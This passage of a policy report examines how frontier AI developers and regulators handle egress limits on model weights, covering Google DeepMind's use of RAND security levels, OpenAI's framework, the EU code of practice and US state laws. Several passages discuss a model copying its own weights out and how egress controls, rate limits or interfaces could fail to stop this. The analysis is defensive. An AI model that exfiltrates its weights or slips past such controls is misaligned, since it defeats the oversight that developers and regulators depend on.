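OpenAI's policy is also likely to change. In August, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI said the revision would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. It did not say whether the new version would include a security standard for Critical models or a limit on outgoing data.

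### How Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels

Google DeepMind added security levels to its policy in February 2025 and said they would help identify where the company most needed to prevent the theft of model weights (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of the policy, 3.1, is dated April 17, 2026 in the company's list of versions.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a higher risk of severe harm without further safeguards. For each, it recommends a security level based on RAND's scale. The table adds what RAND's 2024 report lists for outgoing data at those security levels.

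| What the model can do | Google's recommended level | RAND's output limit at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Help attackers with low to medium resources cause severe additional harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | None |
| Give enough help with major cyberattacks to cause severe additional harm | 2+ | None |
| Systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result | 2+ | None |
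| Make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 | Less than 1 percent of the weights per year, but only for one of three ways of working with them |
| Fully automate any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at a similar cost | 4 | About 5 percent of the weights per year, enforced by hardware |

Google added Level 2+, which builds on RAND's SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced outside groups. The examples, none of which limits outgoing data, include background checks, a dedicated team for insider risk, simulated attacks, and sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs.

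A member of GovAI, writing in a personal capacity, welcomes the new level in the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Earlier versions of the framework recommended ordinary SL2 for the same misuse risks. The change should make theft harder, but it does not include RAND's output limits.

As a result, the two companies treat similar weapons capabilities differently. Anthropic introduced its egress controls when it could not rule out that a model would help people make such weapons. For a comparable capability, Google recommends a security level for which RAND specifies no output limit. Google could still limit output, since it says its actual security may exceed the recommended level.

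Google's reason is that the people who would gain the most help with such weapons probably could not steal the weights themselves. It doubts that they could match RAND's OC3 attackers, such as cybercrime syndicates. But a syndicate could steal the weights and then publish them or sell them to a group that lacks the skill to steal them. Google acknowledges that a leak of such weights could be highly damaging, because defenses against some of these weapons are hard to build.

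For cyber capabilities, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want the model but recommends only level 2+. It thinks automated defense and social adaptation could reduce the harm, so stricter security is probably not worth the loss of innovation. Its framework has only one critical level for cyber capabilities, so a model far above that level would not automatically need more security. OpenAI separates High from Critical cyber capabilities, but its 2025 framework did not specify the security standard for Critical.

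### What adopting a RAND level commits Google to

RAND's output limits would apply to Google's models only at levels 3 and 4, but Google's framework does not require them even at those levels. Google explains in a footnote that it refers to the "security goals and principles" of RAND's levels, not to the concrete measures RAND calls benchmarks. To support this choice, it cites RAND's statement that the benchmarks are not a complete standard.

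At level 4, Google therefore aims to stop the same leading state hacking groups as RAND's SL4, but it does not promise to use RAND's methods, which include the 5 percent cap. Google says level 3 "may include" measures to prevent data exfiltration and level 4 may add measures to isolate the weights. An egress cap would fit either description, but so would other controls.

Whether a developer adopts RAND's goals or its measures matters most at SL4, because SL3, even read literally, would not always require a volume cap.

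Google may also have a practical reason to leave the measures out, though it has not stated one. RAND's SL4 cap is far too low for traffic on the scale of Google's services, so Google could hardly offer its most capable model to the public under it. Adopting only the goal leaves Google free to look for another way to stop the same attackers.

The goal is still demanding, because a state group that takes over a server holding the weights and can send data at full speed could copy the model before anyone responds. A company without an egress cap would have to show that other controls would prevent this. An outsider could reasonably ask Google for that explanation at level 4, but could not cite the framework as a promise to limit egress.

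The framework also lets Google accept less than the recommended level. Google may proceed with a model if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches how other companies protect similar models. Google may also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks, in which case an egress limit would have no purpose.

Google argues that security has limited social value if a thief can get the same capabilities from a less protected company. This is reasonable for harm from misuse, since if five developers have equally dangerous models, a strict egress cap at one leaves four easier targets. But each company can use the others' weak security to justify its own. If none limits egress, all can claim to match the industry. Companies publish few details of their security, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

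Google makes a similar argument about level 4, which it says the whole field must adopt, so the level is partly advice to the industry. Thieves might still prefer Google's model to a competitor's because it is better or cheaper to run, so a cap at Google alone could reduce harm even if other companies were slow to adopt one.

The GovAI member's review criticizes Google's framework for relying on internal judgment with little outside accountability. Google says it may involve outside experts "as needed" but does not explain when they would take part or what they would see. The review contrasts this with Anthropic's plan to seek outside review of some Risk Reports. Google could therefore decide privately that a model needed level 4 and that its existing egress controls were good enough.

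For models that can speed up or automate AI research, Google wants security measures to protect against a model that tries to copy itself out, as well as against human thieves. Google acknowledges that RAND did not design its levels for the first threat, and says it uses them because they are the most useful reference available. Google's aim of guarding against both threats favors a hardware cap, which would limit how much data can leave whether a model or a person is sending it.

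### Google DeepMind's proposal for a narrow interface

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes limiting the number of people who can access model weights on their own authority. Staff would develop models through interfaces that support ordinary machine learning work, and the company would then harden those interfaces against attack to stop weights from leaking through them.

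They propose a narrow API, a small set of operations that a program may request, with controls on it to detect or prevent exfiltration. If someone could plausibly extract the weights through repeated requests, they would add rate limits. The proposal resembles the reviewed functions that RAND accepts at SL3.

A narrow API helps because the security team knows what each operation should return. An operation that measures a model's error on a set of questions needs to return only one number, perhaps 4 bytes long. If a program calls it a million times a day, the total is 4 MB, and a 1 GB response would be an obvious sign of theft. Such a response would be much harder to judge if the interface let staff run any code.

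Deciding when the rate limits should start is harder. It requires working out how much each permitted operation reveals about the weights and whether a series of them could reveal the rest. A company that adds limits only after finding a plausible attack has no protection against one it has overlooked. A fixed cap on volume would apply from the beginning, but it would also restrict harmless research. Shah and colleagues do not propose a figure for either kind of limit.

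Their approach to testing would suit an egress limit. They want teams that attack a company's safeguards to work separately from the people who built them, and to have extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may put in much more effort. A team testing the API could start with a valid staff account and a complete list of operations, then see how much of the weights it could recover in a month.

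These measures remain a research proposal. Shah and colleagues call their approach exploratory and expect it to change. Google DeepMind's framework cites the part of the paper on misuse, which includes the section on security, but only as a reference for other safeguards, such as training models to refuse dangerous requests. The citation does not commit the company to a narrow API or to rate limits.

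### Comparisons across companies

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, though some of the most advanced might be starting on parts of SL4 and others still seemed to be at a much lower level. She did not place individual companies on the scale or rate their egress controls.

Even SL3 does not require a volume cap, so her estimate cannot show how many companies had one. The estimate is also more than a year old, and OpenAI, for one, has since reported major changes to its security.

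Thiergart also said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops in 2025, though she expected developers to move them into data centers. A company's description of its data centers would not reveal these copies. A limit at the edge of a data center does not protect a copy on a laptop, so a developer that stated a volume cap would also need to say that no complete copy existed outside the area the cap covered.

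METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers with published frontier safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It compares only what the companies have written, and a company can have a detailed policy and weak controls, or the reverse.

A safety rating that relied on public documents would have the same weakness. If it gave points for mentioning egress, OpenAI would score better than Google DeepMind because of one sentence in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which does not show that OpenAI's weights are harder to steal. A more useful rating would score separately whether a company states a limit, whether the limit has a figure and a boundary, and whether anyone independent has tested it. OpenAI would then get only partial credit on the first point, since it has not said whether its restriction limits volume.

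The GovAI reviewer notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published separate frameworks for complying with the law, and thinks the separation was unnecessary. A reader who checked only OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* would miss the company's statement about restricted egress.

A company that hosts models may also have different controls for its own models and for its customers'. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all host Claude. If one of them announced an egress cap for the models it develops, the same cap might not apply to Claude's weights. If a developer publishes some of its models' weights and keeps others closed, as some Chinese companies may do, a cap would matter only for the closed ones.

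The table classifies each developer as of October 2026. "Not stated" means the listed documents give no volume cap, and the last column shows whether the developer has said it does not use one. "Not examined" implies nothing about what a developer has published.

| Developer | Class | Documents and dates | Volume cap | Has it said that it has no cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Deny-by-default egress stated, in the looser form "restricted egress by default"; monitoring for data theft also stated | *Preparedness Framework*, April 15, 2025; *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 28, 2026; statements on Astra and research security, August 7 and 18, 2026 | Not stated | No |
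| Google DeepMind | RAND levels adopted by reference, for their goals and not their specific measures | *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Not stated | No |
| Meta | Not examined | None | Not examined | Not examined |
| Microsoft | Not examined | None | Not examined | Not examined |
| Amazon | Not examined | None | Not examined | Not examined |
| xAI | Not examined | None | Not examined | Not examined |
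| Nvidia | Not examined | None | Not examined | Not examined |
| Mistral | Not examined | None | Not examined | Not examined |
| Chinese developers with closed weights | Not examined | None | Not examined | Not examined |

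## The EU code of practice and US state laws

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk", to protect the models and the physical infrastructure behind them. A voluntary code of practice describes how providers can do this, and its security appendix mentions limits on output. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish what they do.

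### Attackers and measures in the EU code

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), each signatory should define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security should stop. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory expects, given its models' current and likely future capabilities. The code does not list state attackers, so a signatory would include them only if it expects them.

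Anthropic has signed the code, but its ASL-3 standard does not cover insiders who have or can request access to systems that process the weights. The code makes no such exception, and its measures include background checks on people who might reasonably get access to the weights. Anthropic could set a wider goal for the code than for ASL-3, or argue that covering its other insiders is enough.

A company does not need these protections for a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. Otherwise, they apply until the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. This helps explain the phrase "unreleased model parameters", which OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use. Under the code, a model's weights apparently still count as unreleased when the company sells access to the model, because customers receive its answers, not its weights.

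The appendix groups the security measures into five parts.

| Part | Examples |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, software updates, rules on removable media |
| Protection of the weights | A register of every device and location that stores them, encryption, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device |
| Interfaces to the weights | Approval of each person and program, security reviews, output rate limiting |
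| Insider threats | Background checks, sandboxes around models, checks for tampering with training data |
| Assurance | Outside security reviews, simulated attacks, intrusion detection |

To check an egress limit, an inspector could compare the register with a map of the network and see whether any copy of the weights is stored where the limit doesn't apply.

### Output rate limiting as an example, not a requirement

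The appendix calls for "hardening interfaces with access to model parameters, using methods such as output rate limiting". The stated objective is to reduce the risk that someone will remove the weights. The appendix mentions rate limiting only as an example and doesn't specify a rate.

A signatory may also replace the whole measure with an alternative that achieves the same objective, but it must justify the choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. For example, a company could argue that its interfaces cannot leak the weights at any speed because they return only a few fixed kinds of result. Signatories may also introduce security measures in stages as their models become more capable.

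Even a company that follows the example literally might not limit its total outgoing data, because the measure applies to interfaces and a thief could use many of them at once.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that access through interfaces to the weights "is rate limited", which matches the example in the code's appendix. It lists "restricted egress by default" under insider threats, and the code's measures against insider threats include sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out. OpenAI may therefore have meant the egress restriction mainly for misbehaving models, which would make it weaker evidence of a limit on human thieves.

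### Signatories and their reports

The European Commission's list of signatories in September 2026 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. TechInformed reported that Meta refused to sign any of the code and that no Chinese company was on the first list. The full list has 21 names besides xAI, but the security chapter matters only for companies with systemic-risk models, which many of the smaller signatories may not have.

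A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the law. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it has to show compliance in some other way. Signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a systemic-risk model on the market, although the office can allow a short delay. The report must describe the Security Goal, all the security measures in place, and how the measures meet the goal. It must also describe how closely the measures align with relevant standards or guidance, and the code gives RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* as an example. A company that used the RAND report for this comparison would have to address the output limits in its security levels, at least in general terms.

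The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. A company normally has to update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, so the office could notice if an egress limit disappeared from one report to the next. But the code does not explicitly require numerical settings, so a company might describe its limit in a sentence without giving a number.

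Under the code, signatories give the details to a regulator but publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove anything from the summaries that would weaken their security or reveal sensitive commercial information.

The code also requires a company to report to the AI Office if someone takes a model's weights or the model copies itself out. The first report is due within five days of the company learning of the model's involvement, and must describe the chain of events as far as the company knows it. A final report is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The reports could reveal that an egress limit had failed, but only after the weights had left.

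### What the Commission can demand since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. Its AI Office can request information and documents, obtain access to models to evaluate them, and require a company to correct problems or reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

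The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, which must be too late because the press had reported the requests on August 26.

That report was Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. She said the security questions were mainly about how companies reduce risks to prevent people or AI from stealing the model. She did not mention egress limits, though one would be a natural part of a company's answer. The Commission also asked how much access companies give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release.

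It is unclear how many companies received the security questions. The Commission confirmed more than 30 recipients in total, but Euractiv and Mondaq connect that number with a separate set of questions about copyright. Virkkunen said some providers received no security request because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. In October, she confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The requests to Chinese companies show that the Commission also questions companies that have not signed the code, though possibly only about copyright.

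Mätzler notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A company must still answer, and if it does not, Euractiv explains, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply. Mondaq adds that an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply can also lead to a fine. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing the replies by October 11 and notes that a request does not establish that a company broke the law.

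The Commission's power to ask for an egress figure is clearer than its power to test one. An evaluation normally examines what a model can do, which a tester could learn by sending it questions. To test an egress limit, the tester would need to control a server that holds the weights and try to send data out. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure environments where it can examine advanced models itself, but examining a model there would not test the developer's own network.

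Visits to a developer's premises might help, but Mondaq mentions them only for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot from the same company as the underlying model, and not for the models themselves. If the Commission can't inspect the network, it would have to rely on documents, or require the company to reduce a risk and prove that it had.

The AI Office has some of the expertise it would need. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that more than 40 people work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. They could use a bandwidth figure to calculate how long a theft would take, but they would have to trust the figure unless someone tested it.

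The code does not require companies to let outsiders test their egress limits. It lists regular outside security reviews only "as appropriate", for companies without enough expertise of their own. It also lists frequent simulated attacks, which a company's own staff can carry out. A company that has an outside review includes the report in its Model Report as far as confidentiality allows.

Models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have a transitional period, according to Arab 48. That would include Claude Opus 4, the model for which Anthropic introduced its egress controls. Anthropic's later models do not get the extra time.

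### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders.

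The act does not name egress limits or any other technical control for weights, and it sets no minimum level of security. A company with weak protection could comply if it described that protection accurately and followed the rest of its framework.

SB 53 allows redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. These rules apply only to redacted text, so it is easier for a company to say only that it "limits egress" than to include a figure in its framework and redact it.

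The act does not require an outside audit. A framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards, but the company decides what they examine. A developer generally must report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. A state-backed group could therefore quietly copy a model without the developer having to report it, whereas the EU code would require a report within five days.

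New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, and as later amended it closely follows California's approach. Large developers must publish a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights, but they may redact it. The act does not prescribe an egress limit or require an outside audit. The governor announced a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

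### A stated limit with no number

The table shows what officials could do if a developer writes, "We limit egress from the environments that hold our weights," and gives no figure. The "not examined" entry for Illinois's SB 315 implies nothing about what that act requires.

| Law | Who could demand the number | Who could test the limit | If the statement is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, through a formal request | Outside reviewers the company hires; the Commission's own power to test a network is unclear | Orders to reduce the risk; fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
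| California's SB 53 | The attorney general, in an investigation or lawsuit | No official tester; possibly experts in a lawsuit | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The attorney general, in an investigation or lawsuit; the oversight office could also ask | No official tester; possibly experts in a lawsuit | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
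| Illinois's SB 315 | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

The statement would plainly be false if the company had no limit. It would be harder to judge if the limit covered the company's own servers but not those of its cloud partners. The statement would still be literally true if the limit was too loose to slow a thief.

The laws would treat that last case differently. The Commission could accept that the company had told the truth and still find its security inadequate, because the AI Act requires adequate protection. California's attorney general would have to show that the company had broken its own framework or made a materially misleading statement. SB 53 also excuses a false statement about the framework if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Either regulator could prove a violation much more easily if the company had published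 a figure.

OpenAI published its framework partly to meet California's requirements, so it probably must now follow the framework's sentence about "restricted egress by default." If OpenAI removed the restriction but left the sentence in place, the state's attorney general could take action. If it kept the restriction but approved more exceptions, it could argue that the default had not changed.

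The maximum penalties also differ. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to 3 percent of that revenue, or $600 million, in the EU, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. A regulator would probably impose less for one vague sentence.

Officials would first need a reason to doubt the statement, which an employee might give them. A network engineer who knew that the limit did not exist could report this to the AI Office through a secure whistleblower tool, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes. SB 53 also protects some employees who report violations, mainly those whose work involves managing the risk of serious incidents, so the engineer's protection could depend on their job.
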